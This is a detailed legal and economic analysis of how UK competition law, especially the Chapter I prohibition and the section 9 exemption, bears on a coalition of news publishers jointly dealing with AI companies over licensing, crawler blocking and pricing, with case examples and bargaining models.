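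The clearest case of price fixing would be a common rate, such as an agreement among members to charge £0.001 per use or never to charge less. It would still be price fixing even if they remained free to make their own deals elsewhere. The CMA considers joint pricing likely to restrict competition by object, even when the parties can also sell independently, if it coordinates what some of their customers pay. It takes the same view of competitors using a standards agreement to fix the price of substitute intellectual property.

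Calling the rate a recommendation would not make it lawful. In 1972 the European Court of Justice ruled against a Dutch association of cement dealers that had issued target prices as well as binding ones. It reasoned that a target price lets each seller predict with reasonable certainty what the others will charge. British courts still generally follow EU competition rulings from before 2021. In 2004 the European Commission fined the Belgian architects' association €100,000 over a recommended scale of minimum fees, which set fees as a percentage of building costs. That scale combined a charging method with a rate, as a SPUR price guide would.

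The nearest British case involved sellers who, like publishers, faced a few large buyers. In 2015 the CMA fined an organisation of private eye surgeons £382,500 for recommending that members refuse lower fees offered by a health insurer and for circulating price lists among them. Each surgeon was much smaller than the insurers, but that did not entitle the surgeons to coordinate their response.

### How a single remark can break the law

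Publishers can also infringe the Chapter I prohibition by exchanging information, even if they agree on nothing. Competition depends on each firm being somewhat unsure what its rivals will do next. A publisher may watch its rivals closely and adapt to what they do, but it may not have contact with them that reveals its own plans or influences theirs if the object or effect is to remove that uncertainty.

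Suppose the commercial director of one newspaper tells a SPUR working group on audit rights that the paper's AI licence expires in the spring and that it will hold out for double. Nobody replies, and the group returns to the agenda. The others now know what a competitor intends to ask for, and any of them negotiating with the same AI company can safely ask for more. The CMA presumes that a firm which hears such a disclosure and stays in the market will take account of it, unless the firm publicly distances itself or reports the disclosure to the authorities. The silent listeners could therefore be liable along with the speaker. The presumption applies only to people who knew what was disclosed, and an unread email is not enough by itself, but someone who sat through the meeting would struggle to claim ignorance.

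Discussing prices with competitors even once can break competition law. Balmoral Tanks, a maker of water storage tanks, declined an invitation to join a price-fixing cartel but discussed prices with its members at a single meeting in July 2012. The CMA fined it £130,000, and Balmoral lost its appeals. A disclosure can also break the law without containing a number. In a case about an antidepressant, the Competition Appeal Tribunal held that one supplier's assurance to a competitor that its "strategy hasn't changed at all" infringed by object in the circumstances. Publishers might easily say the same about their approach to OpenAI.

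Members need to keep more than prices to themselves. The CMA's examples of conduct that restricted competition by object also include exchanges of information about future commercial strategy, sales forecasts and a potential entrant's launch plans. For a publisher selling to AI companies, the equivalents are the date of its next negotiation, the uses it is willing to license, the length of contract it wants and the offer at which it would walk away.

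Information that has already appeared in the press is less sensitive, but members can reveal more by commenting on it. If a newspaper reports that an AI company paid a publisher a certain sum, anyone can discuss the report. If that publisher's representative tells other members that the figure is "about right", the publisher has given its competitors new information by confirming it. The CMA makes a similar distinction between a customer's account of a rival's price and the rival's own. An AI company, as the customer, has an incentive to claim during negotiations that the Guardian accepted less. Hearing this from the AI company is an ordinary part of bargaining, but checking it with the Guardian would be an exchange between competitors.

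Public speeches need care too, because a statement made openly can still raise competition concerns. The CMA gives the example of a chief executive who tells investors that the industry needs a general price increase and offers to follow any competitor that announces one, which it treats as a possible invitation to collude. It advises firms to announce only their own plans and not to speak for their sector. Buttle's remarks about usage did concern the whole sector, but they were very different from the CMA's example because they contained no price and disclosed no member's plans. A newspaper executive who told a conference that prices would rise if every publisher held firm would be much closer to it.

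### Why existing AI deals raise the risk

Some SPUR members, including the Financial Times, had already signed AI deals when the coalition began, while others, including the Telegraph, had not. A publisher negotiating its first deal would want to know what the buyer offered other publishers, what it conceded and how long the talks took.

A publisher with licensing experience would gain from telling other members what it is paid. If the Financial Times told the Telegraph what OpenAI pays, the Telegraph would have less reason to accept a lower offer, and the Financial Times would be less likely to face a cheaper rival when its own contract came up for renewal. OpenAI would pay both more. There is no public evidence that any member has done this, and confidentiality clauses in the licences probably discourage it, but the incentive is strong and the conversation would seem natural between colleagues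 on a committee.

The members' experience is also part of SPUR's appeal. The Guardian's Douglas McCabe described the founders as "organisations that can get deals", and Digiday wrote that the Associated Press (AP) brings expertise in how news content is valued, licensed and enforced. AP can lawfully share some of that expertise, such as why a licence needs an audit clause or how to define archive material. It should not disclose what it charged for its archive, or how far it dropped its price to keep an audit clause. Having an outside lawyer teach the general lessons, without knowing any member's terms, would be safer still.

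Rivals can sometimes work out each other's prices from other information. The CMA gives the example of luxury hotels that exchange their occupancy rates and revenues, from which each can calculate what the others charge. SPUR's telemetry could allow a similar calculation. If a publisher has disclosed that a licence brings in £50,000 a month, and other members can see that the AI company used its articles 50 million times that month, they can calculate a price of £0.001 per use. Usage counts therefore need the same protection as prices. SPUR's profile already requires intermediaries to keep each publisher's records separate, which is an important safeguard.

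### Passing information through a third party

Members could comply with all of this in their meetings and still exchange information through someone they all deal with. Competition lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the common contact as the hub and the competitors as the spokes. The CMA can also hold the hub liable if the hub knew about the anti-competitive aim and meant to contribute to it, or could have foreseen it and accepted the risk. A publisher has not infringed if it gave its terms to an adviser in confidence and could not reasonably have foreseen that the adviser would pass them on.

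Consultants are an obvious hub in a small industry. Buttle, who worked on the Financial Times's deal with OpenAI, also founded a consultancy, DJB Strategies. There is no sign that Buttle has passed on anybody's terms, but a person with that history knows things that other members would find useful and cannot be made to forget them. SPUR should have a written rule that people working for the coalition may not advise members on AI prices at the same time, or use one publisher's confidential terms when helping another.

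Marketplaces raise a similar problem on a larger scale. A marketplace that handles sales for hundreds of publishers will have data on what each charges, and it might suggest prices to newcomers. Suggestions based on published rates raise little concern, but if the marketplace uses confidential rates from competing newspapers, those newspapers may in effect be setting prices together through its software. The law firm Osborne Clarke has described how such shared tools can pass price plans and market strategies between rivals.

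The CMA is investigating a suspected example in another industry. According to its *Suspected anti-competitive conduct in relation to hotel accommodation services*, it opened a case against Hilton, IHG, Marriott and the data company CoStar on 24 February 2026, two days before SPUR's launch. It suspects that the hotel chains shared sensitive information through STR, a CoStar analytics tool. The CMA stressed at the time that nobody should assume the companies had broken the law, and it planned to gather information until August. Whatever the outcome, a marketplace for news would be wise to assume that the CMA understands how such tools work.

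### The BBC and Sky's earlier case

Two of SPUR's founders belong to groups that have recently admitted exchanging information unlawfully. In March 2025 the CMA found that Sky, BT, ITV, the BBC and the production company IMG had shared details of what they paid freelancers, such as camera operators and sound technicians, who worked on sports programmes (*Sports broadcast and production companies fined £4 million in freelancer pay investigation*). It found 15 infringements between 2014 and 2021, each between two companies.

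| Company | Infringements | Fine | Reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 10 | None | Immunity for reporting first |
| BT | 6 | £1,738,453 | 15% leniency, 20% settlement |
| IMG | 6 | £1,737,820 | 40% leniency, 20% settlement |
| ITV | 5 | £339,918 | 42.5% leniency, 20% settlement |
| BBC | 3 | £424,165 | 20% settlement |

The infringements in the table add up to 30 because each one appears under both companies. The fines came to £4,240,356.

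The exchanges were short and casual. In messages published in the CMA's *Businesses handed £4.2 million in fines following freelancer pay investigation*, one company told another its daily rate for a type of studio worker, and the other replied that this was "exactly the same as we pay". Another wanted to avoid a "bidding war", and a third thought it sensible to "present a united front". Mayer Brown's *Employers take note* (2025) reported that some of the information concerned future pay rises. The CMA classed all 15 infringements as restrictions by object, so it did not have to show that any freelancer had earned less.

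These companies were buying labour, while SPUR's members are selling journalism, but the same rule applies. A company that knows its rivals' rates has less reason to offer better terms, whether that means paying more or charging less. In most of the freelance exchanges the companies explicitly wanted to coordinate pay, whereas SPUR has a legitimate technical project. That project would protect the discussions it needs, but a technical committee does not need to know what any member earns from OpenAI.

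The case also shows that a private message can create legal risk years after it is sent. The CMA's *Suspected anti-competitive behaviour relating to freelance labour* gives July 2022 as the start of the investigation, and the earliest infringements dated from 2014. The CMA read emails and WhatsApp messages. Sky took part in more of the infringements than any other company but paid no fine, because it reported them before the investigation opened. Every SPUR member therefore has to consider that another member could be the first to report a careless exchange. The CMA also offers individuals up to £250,000 for information that leads to a cartel investigation. The BBC and Sky have a further reason for caution, because the CMA can increase a fine for a business that has infringed before.

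### Safeguards that would work for SPUR

The CMA recommends that competitors check the agenda before they meet, keep to it, take accurate minutes and circulate them quickly. It also suggests bringing a competition lawyer. SPUR needs one whenever members discuss licensing or charging methods, or prepare for a meeting with an AI company, because a question such as "what should we ask Google for?" can quickly turn into a discussion of price. It has little need for one when engineers are choosing a date format.

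Members also need to know what to do if somebody mentions prices or confidential terms. The listener should object at once, ask for a change of subject and, if the conversation continues, leave and make the reason clear. The minutes should record the objection. Leaving quietly or complaining to a colleague afterwards would not be enough, because the others must understand that the listener wanted no part in the discussion. The same rule has to cover WhatsApp groups and conference dinners, where there are no minutes and usually no lawyer.

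Separating the people is harder. Ideally, nobody who negotiates a publisher's AI licences would sit on a SPUR committee. The publisher would send an engineer or a standards specialist, and would keep any sensitive information the project needed within a "clean team", a small group with no commercial role. A large newspaper group can do this for the technical committee. It will not work for the board, whose members need enough authority to commit their companies and may well approve those companies' largest AI deals. A local publisher may have one person doing everything. In these cases, the rules have to restrict what people discuss. The board can discuss the standard, the budget and lobbying, but not anybody's negotiations.

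SPUR might reasonably want to collect market data, for instance to show ministers how little small publishers earn from AI. An independent firm could gather the figures under a confidentiality agreement and publish only combined figures. These must come from enough publishers to hide what each one charges. If only two contribute and the average is £0.0012 per use, the one that charges £0.001 can work out that the other charges £0.0014. American regulators used to have a rule of thumb that required at least five contributors, none supplying more than a quarter of the data, and figures at least three months old. They withdrew it in 2023, partly because modern software can extract more from such data, but it remains a sensible minimum for this kind of survey.

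Three months would be far too recent for AI licences. In some earlier cases the European Commission treated individual firms' data as historic after a year, but the CMA considers data safely historic only when its age is several times the length of a typical contract. If AI licences commonly run for two or three years, a rival could still learn something useful about the next round from the terms of the first large news deals, which date from 2023. SPUR should therefore rely on aggregation more than age. It should not circulate individual contracts as examples, even expired ones with the names removed, because members would probably guess whose they were in such a small market.

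The June 2026 versions of SPUR's FAQ page and the SPUR Coalition's home page do not include a competition policy. The coalition may have one in its membership terms or internal rules, and the BBC's and Sky's lawyers probably asked for one, given the two companies' recent experience. Publishing it would still be worthwhile, because AI companies that SPUR invites onto its advisory board will want to know how it prevents publishers from comparing the companies' offers. Two pages would be enough to list the forbidden subjects, the rules for meetings and the person to call when something goes wrong.

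## Deciding separately whether to block, refuse or sue

A publisher that shares no pricing information with its rivals must still decide whether to give AI companies access to its articles. It can block their crawlers, refuse a licence or sue. Any publisher may do these things alone, but an agreement among competitors not to deal with a particular customer or supplier is a collective boycott.

### Why withholding together is powerful and dangerous

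If only one publisher blocks an AI company, it may hurt itself more than the company. The publisher gives up a possible licence fee and some readers, while the company's chatbot answers from another newspaper's report of the same event.

Suppose six newspapers cover Parliament equally well. An AI company needs two of them for grounding and would pay up to £1 million a year in total, while each newspaper would accept £100,000 rather than get nothing. If the newspapers decide separately and one asks for £400,000, the company can try the other five, so the two that win the business may end up with little more than £100,000 each. If all six agree to block the company until it pays, they can hold out for nearly the whole £1 million. The journalism is the same in both cases, so the extra money comes entirely from taking away the company's alternatives, which competition law exists to protect.

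A joint refusal to license would probably count as an agreement to limit sales, and so as a restriction by object, even if the publishers never discussed a fee. The CMA also treats a "horizontal boycott" as a restriction by object, but uses that term for agreements that aim to harm or exclude a competitor. An AI company is mainly a publisher's customer, but publishers also complain to ministers that chatbots take readers who would otherwise have visited their sites. That makes the AI company a competitor as well, and publishers would find it awkward to deny this to the CMA.

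A blackout in support of joint selling would not become lawful by being short. Publishers might compare it to a CMA example in which seven retail chains negotiate together with a confectionery manufacturer and temporarily stop ordering some of its products to get a bigger rebate. The CMA does not regard this as a restriction by object, but those chains operate in different areas and don't compete for the same shoppers, and joint buying can lower prices for consumers. SPUR's founders do compete with each other, and their blackout would support joint selling.

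### Four ways to reach the same blackout

If most British newspapers end up blocking the same AI company, the legality of the blocks depends on how the newspapers decided on them, which the company cannot see.

Each publisher may have had its own reasons. A subscription newspaper may want to protect its paywall, while a small site may be spending too much on serving bots. Ponsford (2026), in *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping*, reported that AI bots were making about 200,000 scrapes a day on Trusted Reviews, a product review site. Separate decisions like these are lawful even if they coincide. For instance, many publishers might act at once when Google introduces the controls over AI use of their content that the CMA ordered in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the CMA expects its decision to strengthen publishers' bargaining position with Google.

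Publishers may also lawfully follow one another without any contact. The Telegraph might read that the Guardian has blocked a crawler, conclude that the AI company now needs the Telegraph more, and block it too in the hope of a better offer. In 1993 the European Court of Justice annulled most of a decision against wood pulp producers whose prices had moved together. It held that parallel conduct proves collusion only if collusion is the only plausible explanation, and the way the market worked was another plausible explanation. The Telegraph could also sensibly respond by selling a licence while the Guardian withholds its content. Because of that temptation, parallel blocking without an agreement will often break down, and if it lasted, an investigator would look for a promise between the publishers.

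If a coalition recommended blocking every AI company that has not signed a licence, the association would be deciding whom its members supply. This is much riskier than publishing a guide that explains how to block each crawler and what a publisher may lose by doing so, because the guide leaves the decision to each publisher. Warning members about bots that disguise their identity or overload servers is also less risky, because anyone can check the technical reason for the warning. SPUR has not announced a recommendation to block all unlicensed AI companies.

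The clearest infringement would be an agreement among publishers to block an AI company until it meets certain terms. It would be an infringement even if the terms didn't include a price, because a promise to hold out for audit rights, for example, also stops the company from finding a publisher that would license its work without them. A member that joined the agreement and then secretly sold a licence would still have taken part in the infringement.

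### What would turn parallel blocking into an agreement

To prove a concerted practice, the CMA would have to show contact between the publishers, later conduct in the market, and a causal link between the two. The most damaging evidence would be a conditional promise, such as a message from one executive offering to block a crawler if another newspaper does the same. Messages that check who has cut off access, or complain about a member that hasn't, would be nearly as damaging, because a publisher that had decided on its own would have little reason to send them.

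Timing matters most when a publisher acts against its own interests. If a struggling local group rejected a generous offer the day after a SPUR dinner, a tribunal would want to know why. The details of the blocks could also be evidence for or against coordination. Publishers that decide independently will tend to block different crawlers on different dates, and some will refuse training but allow grounding. If they all had identical lists and lifted their blocks on the same day, they would need to explain the similarity.

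So far, publishers' public choices have varied. The Reuters Institute describes their options as "sign or sue", or occasionally both. But CJR's *To Survive the AI Age, Publishers Are Finally Working Together* (2026), a commentary by a non-executive director of Guardian Media Group, welcomed SPUR, remarking that "collegiality between news operators is a rare thing". An investigator would want to know how far the new collegiality went.

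A publisher can protect itself by recording its reasons before it blocks anyone. A short note on server costs, lost visits or its own negotiations is enough, preferably written by someone who does not attend SPUR meetings. The note would carry far more weight than an explanation written after hearing from the CMA.

### Lobbying and suing together

Publishers' freedom to lobby together covers a joint complaint to the CMA about an AI company, but not a boycott to pressure a public authority. In 1983 a group of Washington lawyers who defended poor people stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that this was illegal price fixing, even though the lawyers wanted a change in the law and many people thought the old fees were too low. Publishers would take a similar risk if they jointly cut off AI companies until Parliament passed a bill.

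Competitors can also bring a copyright claim together and share the cost of lawyers and technical experts. In February 2025, 14 publishers, including the Guardian and The Atlantic, jointly sued the AI developer Cohere in New York. No UK statute generally exempts joint litigation from the Chapter I prohibition, but courts are very reluctant to penalise anyone for bringing a genuine claim.

The risk rises when the claimants discuss money. To calculate damages, they may need evidence of what each publisher charges for a licence, and those figures should go only to outside lawyers and experts. Settlement is harder to handle than damages. Publishers can reasonably accept a joint payment for past copying, but if they promise each other that nobody will settle until the AI company buys a future licence from all of them at a common rate, they are using the lawsuit to sell licences jointly.

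### The search-only contracts

The CMA is also fairly lenient towards shared template terms that are open and optional and have no effect on price. The "search-only contract" that a group of British websites adopted in June 2026 is open and optional, but it includes a price.

The Movement for an Open Web wrote the "Search only Contract". James Rosewell and Tim Cowen founded the campaign group in 2020 to oppose Google's planned changes to online advertising, according to MediaCat's *Publishers take on gen-AI giants… with CCJs*. Any site can use the contract for free by linking to it from its terms of use or its robots.txt file, which tells crawlers what they may collect. The trade body PPA's *Movement for Open Web (MOW) launches 'Search only Contract' over AI Harvesting* reports that 31 UK sites, including Trusted Reviews and the cycling site Road.cc, had adopted it before the launch.

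Helicopter Investor, an aviation news site, has a version of the *Search Only Terms Contract* that lets search engines index the site and people read it for non-commercial purposes, both without charge. Any other visitor, including an AI company's crawler, owes £500 or another amount set by the site. Ponsford described the usual rate as £500 per article, but under this version the fee covers everything one visitor does on the site in 24 hours. A company that collected 200,000 articles in a day would owe £100 million at the per-article rate, but £500 under this version.

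A site can sue for unpaid fees in the county court. The small claims procedure covers debts up to £10,000, which equals 20 days of visits by one company at the standard fee. It is far from certain that an English court would accept that a program agrees to a contract by loading a page.

The £500 is the problem under competition law, because standard terms that recommend a price are generally restrictions by object. The organisers could answer that each site may choose another fee. They could also argue that the £500 is a deterrent rather than a licence fee, since paying it gives the AI company no right to use the content and every publisher can still negotiate its own deal. That argument is respectable, but Cowen weakened it by saying that the contract "puts a price on content usage by AI" and that a "critical mass" of publishers would force AI companies to negotiate.

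Trade bodies add to the risk when they promote the contract. The Football Writers' Association said it was recommending the contract to its members. Freelance writers who sell their own work are undertakings, so this could count as an association's recommendation on price. The PPA was more careful, calling the contract "an interesting approach" and saying it expected publishers to use different approaches. The Movement for an Open Web could remove most of the difficulty by leaving the fee blank for each site to fill in.

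### X Corp's suit against the music publishers

A case filed in an American court in January 2026 concerns a trade association of music publishers, which own the rights in songs as compositions. The association allegedly used its members' legal rights to force X, Elon Musk's social media platform, to buy licences. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a platform is generally not liable for music that its users post without permission, provided it removes the posts when the owner complains and bans repeat offenders. X relied on that protection instead of buying licences from the publishers.

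In its complaint, X Corp. (2026) accused the National Music Publishers' Association and 18 publishers of using takedown notices as a weapon. In October 2021 the association's president, David Israelite, wrote to the platform on behalf of "all music publishers". He warned of a "massive program" of notices that would turn many of the platform's most popular users into repeat infringers, but said the association would prefer a partnership. The notices began that December and covered more than 200,000 posts in the first year. X said they led it to suspend over 50,000 users.

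The three largest publishers, which X said held at least 60% of the market, did not join the takedowns at first. One of them, Warner Chappell, offered X its own licence in May 2021 and twice reminded X in 2022 that it was staying out. By early 2023, according to X, all three had joined in and no publisher would go ahead with separate licence talks. X compared this with what happened to Peloton, an exercise equipment company, whose talks with several publishers all ended at nearly the same time in 2019. Bloomberg Law's *X's Antitrust Suit Targets Common Music-Industry Copyright Moves* (2026) noted that X also objected to "most favoured nation" clauses, which require a licensee to pay every publisher the highest fee it has promised any of them.

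On 2 April, the publishers asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Music publishers tell judge X's antitrust lawsuit is 'retaliation'*, they said X had not identified any publisher that refused it an individual licence. They argued that the conspiracy allegation rested on Israelite's use of "we" in an offer to talk. They called the suit retaliation for a copyright claim of more than $250 million they brought against X in 2023.

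The music publishers also relied on the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, an American rule that protects people who petition the government or the courts from antitrust liability. They argued that it covers takedown notices because these come before a lawsuit. According to TorrentFreak's *Music Publishers Ask Court to Dismiss X's 'Weaponized DMCA' Antitrust Suit* (2026), the rule does not protect baseless or "sham" claims, and X alleged that many of the notices were baseless.

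Their last main argument was that X had suffered no "antitrust injury", because none of X's competitors had taken part. X had just lost another case on this point before the same judge, Jane Boyle, who on 26 March dismissed its claim that advertisers had organised a boycott of the platform, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026). The law firm Simpson Thacher (2026), which acted for one of the advertisers, quoted Boyle's finding that X complained only that "its customers collectively chose X's competitors over X". Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, argued on appeal that this was wrong, because joint bargaining through a trade association directly harms the business on the other side. X has since dropped its claims against the advertisers' federation, as Law360's *X, Ad Group End Fight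 Over Alleged Ad Boycott Scheme* reported.

Boyle never ruled on the music publishers' arguments. On 16 July 2026 both sides asked the courts to end the antitrust and copyright suits permanently, without saying whether they had settled, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's X, Major Labels End Dispute Over Music on Social-Media Platform* (2026). John Newman, an antitrust professor, had told Bloomberg Law that X's antitrust suit could well survive a motion to dismiss, while Kristelia García, a music law professor, saw the notices as the publishers' only real remedy.

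### What would carry over to British news publishers

Newman also said that when competitors combine to force worse terms on somebody, "it doesn't matter if they're using an otherwise legal tool". The same is true in the UK. Every newspaper has the right to block a crawler, just as every music publisher has the right to send a takedown notice, but competitors must not agree to use those rights together as leverage. If SPUR wrote to an AI company on behalf of all its members, warning of coordinated blocking and offering talks, the CMA could treat the letter as strong evidence of an unlawful decision.

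The publishers' best factual argument would also help in Britain. A newspaper that had kept answering licence requests and, like Warner Chappell, had made its own offers could show that it was still competing. If an AI company asked the Guardian and the Telegraph for separate licences and both told it to speak to SPUR, it would have a much stronger complaint than X had.

The American legal defences would help little in Britain. The CMA can act without an injured competitor, and a customer that overpaid can claim damages. X might still have struggled to win damages, because it had not bought the licences it said were overpriced. UK law has no direct equivalent of the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, and its protection for genuine litigation would not obviously cover a blocking campaign.

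Blocking also differs from sending a valid takedown notice, which removes material that the platform had no right to show. News publishers that block together would be withholding articles they could have sold, which is closer to an agreement to limit supply and harder to defend as copyright enforcement.

SPUR's members could face a similar claim in the United States. The antitrust injury defence might be weaker for them than for the music publishers, because a chatbot that answers questions about the news competes with newspapers for readers, whereas X did not compete with the companies it sued.

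## Weighing the benefits of cooperation against the loss of competition

Suppose SPUR's members went further than anything they have announced and agreed to sell grounding licences together at a single price. That would almost certainly be a restriction by object, but it could still be lawful. The section 9 exemption protects an agreement that meets four conditions, which the CMA sets out in its guidance:

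- The agreement improves the production or distribution of a product, or promotes technical or economic progress. Lawyers call these gains efficiencies.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- The agreement contains no restriction that the benefit does not require.
- The parties do not gain the power to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

The publishers would have to prove all four conditions. A court would apply the ordinary civil standard, the balance of probabilities, but would expect "cogent empirical evidence" and not just a plausible theory. Nobody would approve the agreement beforehand, so the publishers would have to assess it themselves. Restrictions by object are less likely to qualify, according to *United Kingdom National Report* (Ostrovsky, 2023). An agreement that qualifies can later lose its protection if the facts change.

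### When a joint price is higher and when it is lower

The effect of joint selling depends on whether the customer can replace one outlet with another. In a hypothetical market, there are five news outlets and one AI developer that wants articles for grounding. Any one outlet is worth £10m a year to the developer, two are worth £14m, three £17m, four £19m and all five £20m. Each additional outlet adds less because it mostly covers the same events. In each negotiation, the two sides split the value the deal adds equally.

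If the outlets negotiate separately, each of them knows that the developer can sign the other four and have £19m of value already. Each outlet therefore adds only £1m and receives £0.5m, which makes £2.5m for all five. If they negotiate as one, the developer has nothing without them. The deal adds £20m, and they receive £10m. Smaller groups fall in between:

| Outlets negotiating together | Value the group adds to the rest | Fee for the group | Fee per member |
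|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1m | £0.5m | £0.5m |
| 2 | £3m | £1.5m | £0.75m |
| 3 | £6m | £3m | £1m |
| 4 | £10m | £5m | £1.25m |
| 5 | £20m | £10m | £2m |

The developer ends up with the same five outlets in every row, so joint bargaining by all five creates nothing new and moves £7.5m from the developer to the publishers. The fee per member rises most when the last outlet joins, because until then the developer could fall back on an outsider worth £10m.

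If the outlets did not overlap at all and each added £4m, they would earn £10m in total either way, so joint bargaining would gain them nothing.

Joint pricing looks much better if the customer needs every outlet. Suppose developers want to sell a service that checks a claim against all five outlets and is worthless if any one is missing. They will buy 20 million checks a year, minus 1 million for every penny in the outlets' combined charge per check.

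An outlet that adds a penny to its own price keeps the whole penny on each check it sells, but the other four bear most of the income lost when developers buy fewer checks. Each outlet therefore keeps raising its price until the price in pence equals the number of checks, in millions, that developers still buy. With five outlets, this happens when each charges 3.33p, which brings the total to 16.67p and leaves developers buying only 3.33 million checks. A joint seller would take all the lost income into account and charge 10p for the five together. Developers would then buy 10 million checks, and the publishers' income would rise from about £556,000 to £1 million, so both sides would gain.

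The first model fits most grounding better. AI companies have launched useful news products after licensing only two or three major outlets, which they could not have done if they needed every one. This evidence is uncertain, though, because the companies may also have used articles without a licence. Training is probably closer to the case without overlap. The members' own price expectations are a useful check. If all the outlets are essential, joint selling lowers the total price, so a publisher who wants a joint price because AI companies pay too little is assuming the first model.

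### Efficiency gains

The most obvious benefit of joint licensing is fewer negotiations. If 80 publishers each negotiated with ten AI companies, they would hold 800 sets of talks. A joint seller would hold ten, although its members would first have to agree on what it could offer. Small titles would gain most, because an AI company may not bother to negotiate with them individually. Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's highest court, recently accepted that individual licensing would carry considerable transaction costs, according to *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026).

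This saving would not offset much loss of competition by itself. Most of it is a saving in fixed costs, which do not vary with the amount sold, and the CMA considers such savings less likely to benefit consumers than savings in the cost of each extra sale. The publishers could also achieve much of it by agreeing common reporting clauses while each title set its own price.

The CMA is more receptive to cooperation that combines different skills or assets. A single feed of articles from many publishers, with the rights cleared, duplicates removed and corrections passed on immediately, could count as an efficiency because no publisher could offer it alone. A shared price list would not count, because it gives the AI company nothing new.

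The publishers also argue, more ambitiously, that higher fees would keep newsrooms open. Suppose £0.5m each is too little and two of the five outlets close. The remaining three are worth £17m to the developer. Each now adds £3m and receives £1.5m, so the developer pays £4.5m and keeps £12.5m, compared with £17.5m before the closures. Low fees would have hurt the developer as well as the publishers. If several developers rely on the same outlets, each has a reason to leave the cost of supporting them to the others.

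To use this argument, the publishers would need evidence that AI licence fees, rather than advertising or subscriptions, decide whether an outlet survives. They would also need to show that they would spend the fees on reporting. A binding commitment would help, because any group of sellers can try to justify higher prices by promising to spend the proceeds well.

### A fair share for consumers

AI companies count as consumers under section 9, because the CMA's definition covers everyone who uses a product directly or indirectly, including businesses that use it as an input. People who use their chatbots count too. The benefits must at least make up for the harm these consumers suffer.

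Keeping newsrooms open would satisfy this condition only if the joint fee were low enough. In the example, the developer keeps £12.5m if two outlets close. It could pay up to £7.5m to keep all five open without being worse off. The joint fee of £10m would leave it with £10m, which is £2.5m less than if the two outlets closed.

A town loses far more than a chatbot does when its newspaper closes, as the publishers could point out, but much of that loss falls on people who never use the developer's product. In a 2020 case on the fees that shops pay when customers use bank cards, the Supreme Court held that benefits to cardholders could not make up for harm to the shops, because the shops were the consumers in the market concerned. The CMA is willing to count benefits to all UK consumers when it assesses agreements to combat climate change, but it has made no similar exception for journalism.

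The publishers would do better to concentrate on benefits to chatbot users. With fewer reporters, an AI system would have less fresh material to draw on, and its users would get poorer answers. Comparing the system's answers with and without particular outlets' material could measure this effect. If losing a local paper made answers about its area much worse, the publishers would have evidence that preserving the paper benefits the relevant consumers, but they would still need to show that the joint price had preserved it.

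### No restriction beyond what is needed

The most helpful British precedent is a 2009 Court of Appeal decision on horse racing. The court accepted that racecourse owners could sell their media rights collectively to support a new company entering a market that previously had only one firm. It found that the project would have been "in reality impossible" without the restrictions. This took the arrangement outside the Chapter I prohibition, so the racecourses did not need the exemption, but the argument about necessity is similar.

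News publishers would struggle to use the same argument, because they already have several AI companies to sell to and a joint price would not bring in another. The comparison would be closer if they pooled their articles to launch their own news chatbot. Even then, the protection might not last. The court said the position could change once the racecourses' licences expired, because an established company would no longer need the same help.

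The publishers would also have to explain why milder measures would not work. In Belgium, a 2022 law provides for press publishers and online services to negotiate under a public authority's supervision, and requires the services to supply the information needed to work out payment. Advocate General Szpunar advised on 19 November 2026 that EU law allows such a procedure, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026). The publishers must keep the information confidential, and either side must be free to walk away. A similar procedure would help a publisher that does not know how much an AI company uses its work, without tying its price to anyone else's.

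British publishers cannot set up a public authority, so a tribunal might not regard the Belgian procedure as a real alternative for them. But they can already ask for usage reports and audit rights in their own licences, and SPUR's telemetry standard makes both easier. If better information would solve most of the problem, a joint price is not indispensable.

A ban on separate deals would be hardest to justify. Suppose the publishers offer a joint licence but each remains free to sell alone. If the outlets are substitutes, a developer that finds the joint price too high can buy from them separately, and competition will lower the fees. If the developer needs all five, it will prefer the joint licence at 10p to separate licences at 16.67p. Freedom to sell alone therefore removes much of the harm and keeps the benefit, provided that the members compete for individual sales rather than all quoting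 the joint price.

### The market and the members' share of it

The fourth condition depends on how much competition would remain, so the publishers would have to define the market. Regulators commonly ask what customers would do if one firm controlled a group of products and raised their price by 5% or 10%. If enough customers would switch to other products to make the increase unprofitable, the market is wider than that group.

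| Possible market | What a developer could use instead | Members' likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Live UK news for grounding | British outlets and agencies outside the group | Strong |
| Live English-language news for grounding | News organisations around the world | Weaker overall, but strong on British stories |
| News archives | Other archives, books and public records | Varies by subject |
| All text for training | Books, websites, forums and computer code | Very small |

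The same article can belong to more than one of these markets. On the night of a Commons vote, a developer cannot use novels or last year's newspapers to tell its users the result. A year later, the report of that vote is one of billions of documents the developer might use for training. An agreement covering both uses would need a separate assessment for each, and a tiny share of training text would not offset a large share of live news.

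No published figure gives SPUR's share of any of these markets, and newspaper market shares can vary widely depending on the measure. In January 2026, when DMGT was trying to buy the Telegraph, the UK government (2026) put DMGT's share of the daily national print market at 50.62%. Digital Look reported an estimate by the media analysts Enders that DMGT and the Telegraph together would have more than 56% by circulation but only about 30% of the national news market by revenue. The German publisher Axel Springer has since moved to buy the Telegraph, and CCPC's *M/26/027* (2026) records that the Irish competition regulator cleared that deal in April. DMGT's and the Telegraph's shares still count together in an assessment of SPUR, because both companies belong to it.

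Print circulation excludes the BBC and Sky News. It is also a poor measure of news consumption in the UK, where 71% of people get their news mainly from the internet, according to the Ofcom figure in Press Gazette's *Nandy minded to seek competition probe into DMGT's Telegraph takeover*. DMGT argued that online news should count equally with print, and the UK government used audience reach to assess DMGT's position.

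Neither measure shows how much an AI company depends on a publisher. A specialist site with few readers may supply the only reliable answer to a technical question, while a popular newspaper may be easy to replace. Shares of licence income would be more informative once enough licences exist. So would shares of the articles that AI systems use for grounding, which SPUR's telemetry might eventually reveal.

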